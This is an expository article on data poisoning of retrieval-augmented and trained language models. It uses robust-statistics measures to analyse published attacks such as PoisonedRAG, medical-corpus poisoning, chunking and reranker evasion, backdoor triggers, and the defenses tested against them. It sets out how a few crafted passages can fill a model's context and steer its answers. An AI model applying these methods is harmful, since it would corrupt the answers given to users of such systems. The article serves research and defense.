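# How Small a Contaminated Fraction Can Capture Retrieval-Augmented and Trained AI Systems

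## What do the breakdown point and the influence function measure, and where does outside data enter an AI system?

Data poisoning means placing adversarial data in a collection that an AI system reads or learns from, in order to change the system's outputs. Language models take in text from web pages, forums, code repositories and shared office folders, and strangers can write to many of these. An attacker will normally control a very small part of this text. How much an attacker needs to control is a quantitative question, and statisticians studied a similar one long before language models existed when they asked how many bad observations it takes to ruin an estimate.

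Robust statistics has two main measures of how data can distort an estimate. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. The influence function is the rate at which an estimate moves when a tiny weight of new data is added at a given point. Both need some adjustment before they can be applied to a system that outputs sentences.

### How outside data gets in

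A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on two things, both of which outside data can affect: its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, and its context, the text it reads when it answers.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, brings outside data in through the context. The operator keeps a corpus, which might hold a company's manuals, an encyclopedia or a crawl of the web, and cuts the documents into passages. When a query arrives, a program called the retriever scores the passages for relevance. In a common design, a smaller neural network has already turned each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. The retriever turns the query into a vector too and keeps the k nearest passages, where k is a small number such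 as five or ten. The system puts these passages into the context next to the query, and the language model, called the generator, writes an answer from them. A new document can affect answers as soon as the retriever's index includes it, without any change to the model's weights.

Training works through the weights. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each next token. A loss function measures how far off each prediction was, and after every batch of text an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Fine-tuning continues this on a much smaller set that the developers have selected for a purpose, for instance questions with good answers. In both cases training amounts to a search for weights θ that make a sum small:

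$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

Here the $z_i$ are the training examples and ℓ is the loss on one of them. Each example adds a term to the sum, so an attacker's example affects the weights in the same way as any other. Deleting that example from the dataset after training does not change the trained model.

Poisoned training data can also plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger, such as a rare phrase. A developer who tests the model on ordinary inputs will probably see nothing wrong. For both kinds of attack, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of test queries on which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, these test queries contain the trigger.

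The contaminated fraction is the number of adversarial items divided by the total number of items, so it depends on which set is counted. Suppose an attacker adds five passages to a corpus of a million, and the retriever ranks all five in its top ten for some query. The attacker's passages then make up about 0.0005% of the corpus but 50% of the retrieved context. For an attack on training data, the denominator is the size of the training set. Claims that an attack needs "only 0.1% of the data" and that it needs half can therefore both be true of the same system.

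### The breakdown point

The simplest model of bad data is a mixture, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Let P be the distribution of the clean data and Q any other distribution at all. The analyst receives data from

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q,$$

so each item comes from Q with probability ε. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, points out how little this need disturb the data as a whole: the cumulative distribution of the mixture differs from that of P by at most ε at every point. The mean can nevertheless end up anywhere. If P has mean zero, the mixture has a mean of ε times the mean of Q, and with ε at 1% and Q centred on a million that comes to 10,000.

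In Huber's mixture chance decides which items are bad. An attacker may be better informed than that. Frank Hampel had introduced the notion of a breakdown point in a 1968 dissertation, and in 1983 David Donoho and Huber gave it a form for a finite dataset and an adversary who inspects all n values, picks any m of them and overwrites those with anything whatever. In the notation of Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, slightly simplified, the breakdown point of an estimator T on a dataset x is

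$$\mathrm{BP}(T,x) = \frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{m : \sup_{y} D\big(T(x),T(y)\big)=\infty\Big\},$$

where y runs over all datasets that differ from x in at most m places and D is the distance between two estimates. It is the smallest share of the dataset that gives the adversary unlimited control over how far the estimate moves.

The whole numbers from 1 to 11 have a mean and median of 6. Changing the 11 to 1,111 raises the mean to 106. A larger replacement would raise it further, without limit, so the breakdown point of the mean is 1/11. For n numbers it is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

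The median of the altered list is still 6. The adversary can raise it more effectively by overwriting small values, because each value moved from below the median to above it shifts the median up by one place. Suppose the adversary changes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a million each. The list now contains the numbers from 6 to 11 and five millions, so its median, the sixth value in order, is 11. This is a bad estimate of the centre, but it is still a value from the clean data, and no five replacements can push the median outside the clean range. If the adversary also overwrites the 6, the median becomes a million, so the breakdown point of the median is 6/11.

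| Values changed (of 11) | Farthest the mean can move | Farthest the median can move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1 |
| 2 | no limit | 2 |
| 3 | no limit | 3 |
| 4 | no limit | 4 |
| 5 | no limit | 5 |
| 6 | no limit | no limit |

Davies and Gather prove that even a cleverer estimator can't survive six, as long as it has the natural property that adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. For such estimators the breakdown point never exceeds (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. A sample they discuss shows why. It consists of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 together with the same three numbers shifted by a large amount λ. Either group could be the real data, and there is no way to tell which from the numbers alone.

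Loh defines the breakdown point as the largest fraction of the data that can be changed without breaking the estimator, which is 0 for the mean and 5/11 for the median of eleven numbers. The other convention counts the smallest number of changes that breaks the estimator, which is one item more.

The difference between overwriting data and adding to it matters more. Someone who posts documents on the web can usually add to a corpus but can't delete from it. To move the median of the eleven numbers above arbitrarily far, an adversary who can only add needs eleven new values, or 11/22 of the enlarged dataset. Inside a RAG context, overwriting is the better model even if the attacker only adds documents, because k stays fixed and every adversarial passage in the top k displaces a clean one.

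### The influence function

Knowing that the median survives five bad values out of eleven tells an analyst nothing about how much harm one bad value does. For that there is the influence function. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. It starts from Huber's mixture, puts all of Q at a single point x, and lets the weight t of the contamination shrink to nothing:

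$$\mathrm{IF}(x;T,P) = \lim_{t\to 0^+} \frac{T\big((1-t)P + t\,\delta_x\big) - T(P)}{t}$$

The distribution $\delta_x$ has all its weight at x. When a small share t of the data is at x, the estimate shifts by approximately t times the influence function at x.

For the mean the calculation takes one line. If P has mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − t)μ + tx, which differs from μ by t(x − μ). Dividing by t leaves

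$$\mathrm{IF}(x;\text{mean},P) = x-\mu .$$

This grows without limit as x moves away, so a very small fraction of the data can have a large effect if it lies far enough out.

For the median, write M for the clean median, F for the cumulative distribution and f for the density, and put the weight t somewhere above M. The new median M + d must have half of the mixture below it, so (1 − t)F(M + d) = 1/2. For small t this means F(M + d) is about 1/2 + t/2. Near the median F rises at the rate f(M), and therefore d is about t/(2f(M)). Contamination below the median gives the same result with the sign reversed:

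$$\mathrm{IF}(x;\text{median},P) = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(x-M)}{2f(M)}$$

The median's influence function does not depend on the distance from a bad point x to the median M. A bad point just above the median has the same effect as one a million units above it, and for a standard normal distribution the size of the influence function is about 1.25 wherever the point lies. The function is bounded, and the bound depends on f(M), the density of the clean data at the median. When f(M) is small, even a median moves easily.

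### Answers that flip

Suppose someone asks a RAG system for the capital of Australia. An attacker who gets it to answer Sydney instead of Canberra has fully succeeded and can't push the answer any further. "Arbitrarily far" has no natural meaning for an output like this, and applying the classical breakdown point anyway gives absurd results.

Davies and Gather show how easily that happens with numbers. If any estimator's output is capped so that values above n become n and values below −n become −n, it can't go to infinity on any dataset, so its formal breakdown point is 1, the best possible score. In one of their regression examples, even an estimator that always returns zero scores 1. They conclude that comparing breakdown points is useful only among estimators that shift with the data, as the mean and median do. That restriction can't be applied to text answers, because no operation on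 documents corresponds to adding a constant to every number in a dataset. A chatbot that could answer only "yes" or "no" would have a breakdown point of 1 under the formal definition, even though one bad document might be enough to reverse its answer.

One fix is to replace the infinity in the definition of the breakdown point with a finite distance. Davies and Gather considered this and opposed it because the definition would lose its simplicity. Infinity does keep the definition simple, since nobody has to choose a threshold and the median of any eleven numbers has a breakdown point of 6/11. But a measure that doesn't depend on the values in the data is less useful when the concern is one particular answer to one particular query, so choosing a threshold seems worthwhile here.

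Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, work the repair out in detail. For a distance η > 0 they define

$$\mathrm{BP}_\eta(T,x) = \frac{1}{n}\min\big\{m : |T(y)-T(x)|\ge\eta \ \text{ for some } y \text{ with at most } m \text{ changes}\big\}.$$

This is the smallest contaminated fraction that moves the estimate by at least η, and the classical breakdown point comes back as η goes to infinity. They pair it with the m-sensitivity, the largest shift that m changes can cause:

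$$\eta_{m/n}(T,x) = \sup\{\eta>0 : \mathrm{BP}_\eta(T,x)\le m/n\}$$

The last column of the table above is the m-sensitivity of the median for the numbers from 1 to 11. Reading the table from the shift back to the number of changes gives the threshold breakdown point. Moving the median by 3 takes three changes, so BP₃ is 3/11.

For a broad class of estimators Ke and Avella Medina derive exact formulas, and the idea behind these is useful well beyond them. An M-estimator of location is a number $\hat\theta$ that solves $\sum_i \psi(x_i-\hat\theta)=0$, where the function ψ gives the pull that each data point exerts from its position. The estimate sits where the pulls balance. To drag it up by η, the best an adversary can do with m changes is to take the m smallest values and send them to plus infinity. This works when

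$$m\,\psi(\infty) \;\ge\; -\sum_{i>m}\psi\big(x_{(i)}-(\hat\theta+\eta)\big),$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the i-th smallest value. On the left is the greatest pull that m bad points can exert together. On the right is the resistance of the clean points that remain, measured at the place where the adversary wants the estimate to go.

For the mean, ψ(u) = u, so a single point can pull without limit and m = 1 is always enough. For the median, which is a limiting case, every point pulls towards its own side with a force of exactly 1. In the example of eleven numbers, now with a target of 9, the clean values from 4 to 11 remain after three changes. Five of them are below the target and two are above, for a net resistance of 3, which the three bad points just match. With two changes, the resistance is 4, so two bad points are not enough.

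So the fraction of data an attacker must contaminate depends on how far any one item can shift the result and how much the clean data limit that shift. The effect of the clean data varies between datasets. In simulations by Ke and Avella Medina, samples with heavier tails, meaning more extreme values, tended to have smaller threshold breakdown points than lighter-tailed samples of the same size.

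Their paper also takes up a case that lies closer still to a text answer. A hypothesis test has only two outputs, reject or don't reject. Zhang, in *The sample breakdown points of tests* (1996), had defined the breakdown point of a test as the smallest proportion of the sample that an adversary must change to reverse the decision. If φ(x) is the decision on dataset x, then

$$\mathrm{BP}(\phi,x) = \frac{1}{n}\min\big\{m : \phi(y)\neq\phi(x) \ \text{ for some } y \text{ with at most } m \text{ changes}\big\}.$$

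This formula uses the margin by which the clean data support the decision in place of a distance. For example, a rule might answer "high" if the median is above 8.5 and "low" otherwise. On the numbers from 1 to 11 it answers "low", and an adversary must change three of them to reverse that. If the cut-off is 6.5 instead, the same data and estimator still give "low", but one change is enough to reverse it.

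Ke and Avella Medina give a real example from a small trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure, in which ten men took calcium and eleven took a placebo. The test did not find an effect. Using one standard robust estimator, they calculate that changing a single observation would reverse that result at the usual 5% significance level, but not at the far stricter 0.1% level. Consistent with this, the same simulations that varied the size of a true effect show that a rejection based on a weak effect takes fewer changes to overturn than one based on a strong effect. If the analogy holds, a RAG system should be easiest to capture on questions where it has few clean sources or where those sources disagree.

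### Capture

An attacker usually wants more than a wrong answer. The aim is some particular output, say a recommendation of the attacker's product, and that calls for one more change to the definition. Write A(q, D) for the system's answer to a query q when its data are D, and a* for the output the attacker wants. The price of capturing that query is

$$m^*(q) = \min\big\{m : A(q,D')=a^* \ \text{ for some } D' \text{ within } m \text{ items of } D\big\},$$

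where D′ may contain added items as well as altered ones. Dividing by the number of items in D′ turns the price into a contaminated fraction, of the corpus, of the context or of the training set according to what D stands for.

When a test has only two outcomes, moving it off one answer moves it to the other. A text question has many possible wrong answers, so it may take fewer bad items to move the system off "Canberra" than to make it answer "Sydney" specifically. The decision breakdown point is therefore a lower bound on the fraction of bad items needed for capture, and capture can require noticeably more.

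An attacker also tends to care about many queries at once, such as every question on a given subject or every input that contains a trigger. Capture then means that a single altered dataset makes the system produce the wanted output on at least a stated share of a stated set of queries. That share is the attack success rate. A figure for the contamination needed for capture is incomplete without the set of queries and the rate, much as a threshold breakdown point is incomplete without its η.

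Nobody can find m* for a large system by trying every possible D′. Experiments can give an upper bound, since if an attack works with fifty documents, capture takes at most fifty. Failed attacks may only mean that the attackers were not good enough, so a lower bound needs a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the answer to a given query. Ke and Avella Medina face the same difficulty with tests whose breakdown points they can't compute exactly. They calculate a lower and an upper limit for how far contamination could push the test statistic. Contamination can flip the test's decision if both limits lie beyond the decision threshold, and cannot if both fall short of it. If the threshold lies between the limits, the question stays open, as it does for much of the evidence on AI systems.

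The breakdown point and the influence function can be measured on a neural network from the outside. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, did this for networks that estimate the parameters of psychological models from data such as reaction times. They fed contaminated data to the trained networks, traced how the estimates responded and looked for the breakdown point. A single item can dominate the estimate of one parameter, the time a person spends on everything other than the decision itself. That estimate has to lie below the shortest reaction time in the data, so one spuriously fast response distorts it. When Wu and colleagues mixed artificial outliers from a very heavy-tailed distribution into the training data, the new networks had bounded sensitivity and a substantially higher breakdown point.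 However, these networks output numbers, and the researchers created the outliers themselves, without an attacker.

### Small doses and worst cases

The influence function and the breakdown point describe the same curve, which shows how far an estimate can move as the contaminated fraction grows from zero. The influence function gives the curve's slope at zero, and the breakdown point is the fraction at which the curve goes to infinity. For the median of a standard normal distribution, one can calculate the whole curve and compare it with the straight line that the influence function predicts. This calculation assumes Huber's mixture, with all the contamination far to the right.

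| Contaminated fraction of the data | Actual shift of the median | Shift predicted by the influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 |
| 50% | no limit | 0.63 |

The prediction is excellent at 1% contamination and decent at 10%, but at 40% it is off by almost half, and it does not indicate the collapse at 50%. The breakdown point is exactly where the collapse occurs, but it does not measure the effect of 1% contamination.

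Neither measure can be inferred from the other. An estimator can behave well under very small amounts of contamination and still break down at a low fraction. For example, a trimmed mean of the same eleven numbers, which drops the smallest and the largest and averages the remaining nine, has a bounded influence function, like the median. Trimming removes a single wild value, but if there are two on the same side, one stays in the average and can move it arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is just 2/11.

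An influence function is useless when applied directly to an answer that flips. As the contamination grows, the answer stays the same and then changes all at once, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. One can instead apply the influence function to an underlying continuous quantity, such as the probability that the model gives to the attacker's output, and then check whether the predicted change is large enough to flip the answer.

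How well this works for a trained network is an empirical matter. Training has the form of an M-estimator, as the sum of losses above shows. But Ke and Avella Medina's exact formulas hold for a convex loss and an estimate of a single number, and they leave the extension to many dimensions to future work. A language model has billions of parameters and a loss that is far from convex. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) say in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of the field, that such systems strain the assumptions of classical theory.

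The two routes into an AI system also differ in how large a fraction of the data an attacker is likely to control. In a large training set, that share may be a small fraction of one percent, so a derivative such as the influence function is the natural first tool, provided the network responds smoothly enough for it to be useful. In a context of ten passages, one bad passage is already a tenth of the data, so it makes more sense to count how many bad passages it takes to capture the system.

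## How does a tiny share of a document collection become most of what the model reads?

A few texts in a corpus of millions can make up the whole context, because the retriever keeps only the k best matches for the query. The other passages have no effect on the answer, however many there are.

### Ranking instead of averaging

Natural Questions, a dataset for testing question answering, has a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Suppose an attacker adds five texts, about 0.0002% of the corpus. If a RAG system picked five passages at random for each query, at least one of these texts would appear in about one context in 107,000. But if the retriever ranks all five at the top for a query, they make up 100% of the passages the model reads.

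Let $s_{(1)}$ be the highest similarity score of any clean passage for the query, $s_{(2)}$ the second highest, and so on. A single adversarial text enters the context when it scores above $s_{(k)}$, and k of them fill the context when they all score above $s_{(1)}$. If m texts score above $s_{(1)}$, with m no larger than k, and the corpus has N clean passages, then

$$\text{share of the corpus} = \frac{m}{N+m}, \qquad \text{share of the context} = \frac{m}{k}.$$

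The share of the context does not depend on N. Dividing that share by the share of the corpus gives an amplification of (N + m)/k, which is about 536,000 in the example and rises as the corpus grows.

In this respect a retriever resembles the maximum of a dataset. A single large enough value becomes the new maximum however many others there are, so the maximum has a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as the mean. A retriever can't switch to something as robust as a median over the corpus, because nearly every passage is irrelevant to the query.

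A larger corpus tends to contain better matches for the attacker to beat, but the effect is small. If the scores of clean passages followed a normal distribution, the best of 126,000 passages would on average lie about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2 million about 5.0. Real scores will not follow this distribution exactly, and a hundred good pages on the subject of the query would probably hinder the attacker more than a million pages about other things.

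### Five texts for each question

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured both the amplification and its effect on answers. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets, had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and added five texts per question to the corpus. In their main setting, the attacker can't see the corpus and has no access to the retriever or the language model. The system retrieved five passages per query, so the attacker's texts could fill the context. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared in the output, and found that this rule gave similar success rates to reading the outputs.

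Two of the corpora come from Wikipedia and the third, MS-MARCO, from web pages. The researchers repeated the attack on a much larger corpus, a full 2018 copy of English Wikipedia.

| Corpus | Clean passages | Five texts as a share of the corpus | Their average share of the context | Attack success rate with PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.00019% | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.00010% | 100% | 99% |
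| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.00006% | 89% | 91% |
| Wikipedia, with the Natural Questions queries | 21,015,324 | 0.00002% | 95% | 95% |

The Wikipedia copy has nearly eight times as many passages as the Natural Questions corpus, but the attack's success rate on the same questions was only two points lower. Without an attack, the system answered 70% of the Natural Questions queries correctly.

Seven other models gave results similar to those of Google's PaLM 2. On Natural Questions, the success rates were 97% for GPT-4, 92% for GPT-3.5, 97% and 95% for two sizes of LLaMA-2, and 88%, 95% and 91% for three sizes of Vicuna. No model's rate was below 88% on any of the three datasets. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the success rates may not carry over to current ones. That caveat doesn't apply to the contaminated passages' share of the context, which depends on the retriever rather than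 the model that reads the passages.

Full access to the retriever's weights raised the attacker's share of the context to between 94% and 100%, but most success rates stayed close to those of an attacker who knew nothing about the retriever.

A poisoned text has to meet two requirements. The retriever must rank it in the top k, and the language model must give the attacker's chosen answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues tested texts that met only one of these. Texts that were certain to rank highly but made no false claim filled essentially the whole context, but produced the chosen answer for 2% to 6% of questions. An earlier kind of attack, which uses strings of meaningless characters that a retriever ranks highly for many different questions, did no better. Poisoned texts can therefore fill the context without capturing the model's answer, and how many bad passages it takes to change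 an answer is a separate question.

The reverse test used false passages about the subject of the question, without any extra effort to make the retriever pick them. On Natural Questions, they made up 48% of the context and succeeded for 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, they made up 99% and succeeded every time. A text that states a false answer to a question will usually resemble the question, so ordinary disinformation gets much of the amplification without being tailored to the retriever.

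### The cost of many questions

The attacker needs five texts for each question. Capturing 1,000 unrelated questions at the same rate would take 5,000 texts, or about 0.19% of the Natural Questions corpus, and texts making up 1% of that corpus would cover about 5,400 questions. The share of the corpus is negligible for an attacker with one target, but it might not be for one who wants to control everything a system says about a large field.

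In a small corpus, the poisoned share grows quickly as an attacker targets more queries. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested a system that retrieves ten documents per query, using two scientific collections of 5,183 and 3,633 documents. They measured only what the retriever selected and did not generate answers. Five poisoned documents aimed at a single query made up 0.10% of the larger corpus and 0.14% of the smaller one. A retriever that combined word matching with a simple measure of meaning gave these documents an average of 5.0 of the ten places in the larger collection and 4.2 in the smaller. Targeting every query in the test set at once took 1,500 documents for 300 queries in the larger collection, or 22.45% of the corpus, and 1,615 documents in the smaller, or 30.77%.

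At that scale, documents aimed at one query also turn up for others. In the larger collection, the average number of poisoned documents in the top ten rose from 5.0 to 6.3. Some of the extra documents displace clean evidence, but they were meant for another question and may not support the answer the attacker wants. They can also displace the poisoned documents intended for that query. With one of the retrievers on the smaller collection, the share of queries with at least one intended document in the top ten fell from 82.4% to 80.5%.

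An attacker would need fewer documents per question if each document worked for many queries. One document can, to some extent, cover different wordings of the same question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, the texts prepared for the original wording still succeeded 87% of the time on Natural Questions, down from 97%. Covering unrelated questions is much harder. The meaningless strings reached the context for many questions but hardly ever changed an answer in the intended way.

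### Documents that can carry almost anything

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "universal" in a different sense in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, which studies poisoning attacks on medical question answering. Each poisoned document still targets a single question. They call the attacks universal because a document aimed at a medical question can contain almost anything and the retriever will still rank it near the top.

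The researchers tested five kinds of content, including invented personal data, invented diagnoses and false statements on subjects far from medicine. They combined these with five sets of medical questions, three retrievers and three corpora: 126,000 passages from textbooks, 301,000 from a clinical reference work and about 2 million research abstracts. For each of the 225 combinations, they measured how often a poisoned document ranked among the top two passages for its question. The rates ranged from 58% to 100%, and most were above 80%. They were nearly the same in all three corpora, even though the largest has about sixteen times as many passages as the smallest. In a smaller test with legal questions, the rates were between 78% and 92%.

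An attacker's text can rank above clean passages partly because the clean passages score low. A retriever scores two texts as similar when their vectors point in similar directions. For one widely used retriever, Contriever, Xian and colleagues found that the vectors of the five best clean passages for a medical question pointed about 70° away from the question's vector on average, where 90° would mean no similarity. These passages got only about 15% to 28% of the score that the question gets when compared with itself. A genuine textbook passage answers a question without sounding much like it, so an attacker can outscore it with text that does.

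When a text that matches a query also contains material on an unrelated subject, its vector shifts. Xian and colleagues measured this shift at 92° to 99° from the direction of the query. Because the shift is nearly perpendicular to the query, an attacker can add the material while barely changing the text's similarity score.

They suggest that longer questions make the attack easier because the added content then has less weight. The exam questions in one set average 177 tokens, and their rates were at least 95% everywhere. But length can't fully explain the results, because with two of the three retrievers, a set averaging only 24 tokens per question had mostly higher rates than a set averaging 63.

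The same geometry can also be used to detect the poisoned documents, because their vectors point in directions that are unusual for clean ones. A filter based on this caught over 98% of the poisoned documents in the medical tests and over 95% of those made with Zou and colleagues' method. The operator must already have trusted documents for the questions that need protection, and the threshold Xian and colleagues chose would also reject about one in twenty of those. The filter was new when they tested it, so neither attack had been designed to evade it.

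### Retrieval depth and competing sources

The effect of a poisoned text depends on the design of the retrieval system. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements, two chunk sizes, two amounts of overlap between chunks, and two language models. They used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice.

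One study compared other retrievers with BM25, a long-established method that scores passages by the words they share with the query. Poisoned passages reached the context 17 percentage points less often with a retriever that follows links between related documents, but only 4 points less often with one that compares vectors. These differences might be smaller for other attacks, because the poisoned passages in this study repeated key words from the question, which raises their BM25 scores. Zou and colleagues found little difference between three retrievers that all use vectors.

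Adding a second database that held a clean copy of the same documents pushed the poisoned passages down by about 1.7 places in the ranking and lowered attack success by 4 points. If the attacker poisoned the second database as well, success rose by 6 points. The clean copy probably helped because it made every good passage appear twice, which raises $s_{(k)}$, the k-th best clean score that the attacker has to beat.

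Retrieving more passages has mixed effects. Going from two passages to five raised the rate at which poisoned passages reached the context by 9 points. But when Zou and colleagues tested greater depth as a defence, it weakened their attack without stopping it. With 50 retrieved passages, their five poisoned texts made up only about 10% of the context, and the attack could still succeed for 41% of questions, compared with more than 90% on every dataset when five passages were retrieved.

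Retrieving more passages (a larger k) lowers the score a text needs to get in, since the fiftieth-best clean passage is easier to beat than the second-best, but each text that gets in makes up a smaller part of the context. A larger k therefore helps an attacker whose text matches the query poorly and hurts one whose texts would have ranked at the top anyway. The second attacker can restore the old share by adding more texts, ten times as many if k goes from 5 to 50. Increasing k thus forces that attacker to add more texts to fill the context, whereas enlarging the corpus with unrelated material has almost no effect.

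### How well the attacker knows the query

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can guess what users will ask, but the guess need not be exact. When questions were rephrased, Zou and colleagues' texts fell from 96% to 83% of the context on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS-MARCO, and stayed at 100% on HotpotQA. Xian and colleagues' medical documents also mostly kept their high ranks, though in the worst cases the rate at which they ranked highly fell by nearly 30 points.

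Sung and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge by revealing only some of the words in a query. Because two words may be the whole of a short query, they looked separately at 162 queries with at least eight informative words each. An attacker who knew two of these words at random, about a fifth of the total, could get at least one of five poisoned documents into the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four words, the figure was 89.5%.

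Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded less often against an AI agent that writes its own search queries while it works on a question, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets. One likely reason is that the agent's searches differ from the question the attacker prepared for. The agent can also search several times and compare what it finds, which may help it resist the attack.

Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any document containing nearly all of the query's words, since poisoned texts often match the query suspiciously well. The filter removed every document written with full knowledge of the query, and on one collection it hardly affected ordinary searches. On the other, it cut a standard measure of ranking quality in half, from 0.267 to 0.134, because many legitimate documents also contain all the words of a short query. To stop attackers who knew only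 four words of the query, the filter had to be so strict that ordinary search nearly stopped working on both collections. Another common technique, which reorders the results to avoid near-duplicates, did not reduce the share of queries whose results included at least one poisoned document.

### Chunking and reranking

Many experiments on poisoning index each document whole and pass the retriever's top results straight to the model. Working systems usually cut documents into chunks, and they often add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate passage and rescores the pair. The reranker takes into account how the words of the two texts relate, while the retriever only compares vectors that it computed separately for each text.

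In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the query survives in its best chunk. With chunks of size 128, documents made by the method of Zou and colleagues kept a median of 32%, and documents from two other attacks kept about as much. All the documents fell below the 70% that the researchers estimated a chunk needs for a reranker to promote it reliably. With chunks of size 512, the median was almost 40 percentage points higher. This may be why Pereira and colleagues found that chunk size hardly mattered when they compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens.

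The loss probably also depends on document length. The false passages in Zou and colleagues' original experiments were only about 30 words long, so each should fit into a single 128-token chunk. An attacker can avoid the problem by keeping texts short or by making each part of a longer text work on its own. Nie and colleagues built an attack that takes chunking into account. At the smallest chunk size, it kept a median of 81% of its similarity, and only 7% of its documents fell below the threshold.

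Reranking is a bigger obstacle. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested several existing attacks on Natural Questions with two rerankers trained only on clean data. The researchers also inserted the target question into every candidate passage before scoring, so that a text gained no advantage by merely repeating it. The generator was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

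| Attack | Success without a reranker | With the first reranker | With the second reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, no access to the retriever | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| An attack with a single document per question | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| False passages with no added effort to match the query | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

The rerankers also made the system slightly more accurate when there was no attack, but they did little against the plain false passages. After reranking, the method of Zou and colleagues worked hardly better than those passages, which suggests that a reranker removes most of the advantage of artificial matching. The attacker still succeeds on about 30% of the questions, roughly as many as with an ordinary false article, using a negligible share of the corpus.

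A reranker also selects the top few passages by score, so the arithmetic of amplification stays the same, but the attacker has to beat a different score. Yang and colleagues designed texts that read as clear and coherent answers, which rerankers score highly. In the full version of the attack, the attacker also uses the reranker's weights, which would be available if the operator used a public model, to alter about 1% of the text. Yang and colleagues report strong results against systems with rerankers, even with a single poisoned document, and found that a version without access to the weights was also effective.

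## How many corrupted passages does it take to change an answer?

The generator's data are the k passages that the retriever picks. The decision breakdown point here is the smallest share of these passages that an attacker must alter to change the answer.

With five passages, the smallest fraction that an attacker can corrupt is 1/5. If all five gave the right answer and the generator counted votes, the attacker would have to replace three. Retrieval rarely finds five such passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to judge the top five passages for 50 queries from Natural Questions, and found that for most queries fewer than three were truly relevant. If two passages give the right answer and the others don't address the question, replacing those two changes the result of the vote. If only one passage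 gives the right answer, replacing that one is enough.

Language models don't count votes, however, and nothing in their basic design guarantees that they do even as well as a vote.

### How much weight one item can get

Most language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each position in the text, a head assigns a score $z_i$ to every item it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the average of the items' vectors with those weights. The usual conversion is the softmax function:

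$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose one item's score exceeds each of the n − 1 others by d. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the highest score gives that item's weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-d}}$$

The item has half of the total weight when $(n-1)e^{-d}=1$, or $d = \ln(n-1)$. So d is about 2.2 for 10 items and 9.2 for 10,000.

| Lead d over every other item | Weight among 10 items | Weight among 10,000 items |
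|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 86% | 0.5% |
| 9.2 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 94% |

In a context with a thousand times as many items, an item needs a lead only about four times as large. The items are tokens, and a passage contains many of them. If m items share the same lead d, together they get half the weight when d = ln((n − m)/m). In a context of 10,000 tokens divided into ten equal passages, a passage whose tokens all have the same lead needs a lead of 2.2 to get half the weight, the same as one item among ten.

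An attention head's output is therefore a mean whose weights depend on the data. If scores could be arbitrarily high, a single item could dominate the output no matter how many others there were.

*SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula as a bound and shows the takeover in small transformers trained to determine whether every number in a list is positive. When a list contained 70, far outside the training range, nearly all the attention went to that number and the model classified the whole list as positive, even though the models could still classify each number correctly on its own. The problem is not inevitable, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that the researchers fine-tuned on the task coped with large numbers.

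This derivation covers only one attention head, but a language model has many heads in each of many layers, and its other components also affect the output. A false passage can therefore dominate one head without changing the answer. The answer can also change even if no passage receives half the weight in any head. The formula shows only that softmax attention, unlike a median, has no built-in limit on how much one item can influence the result. Experiments are needed to find how many corrupted passages it takes to change an answer in practice.

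### Altering one, two or three passages out of three

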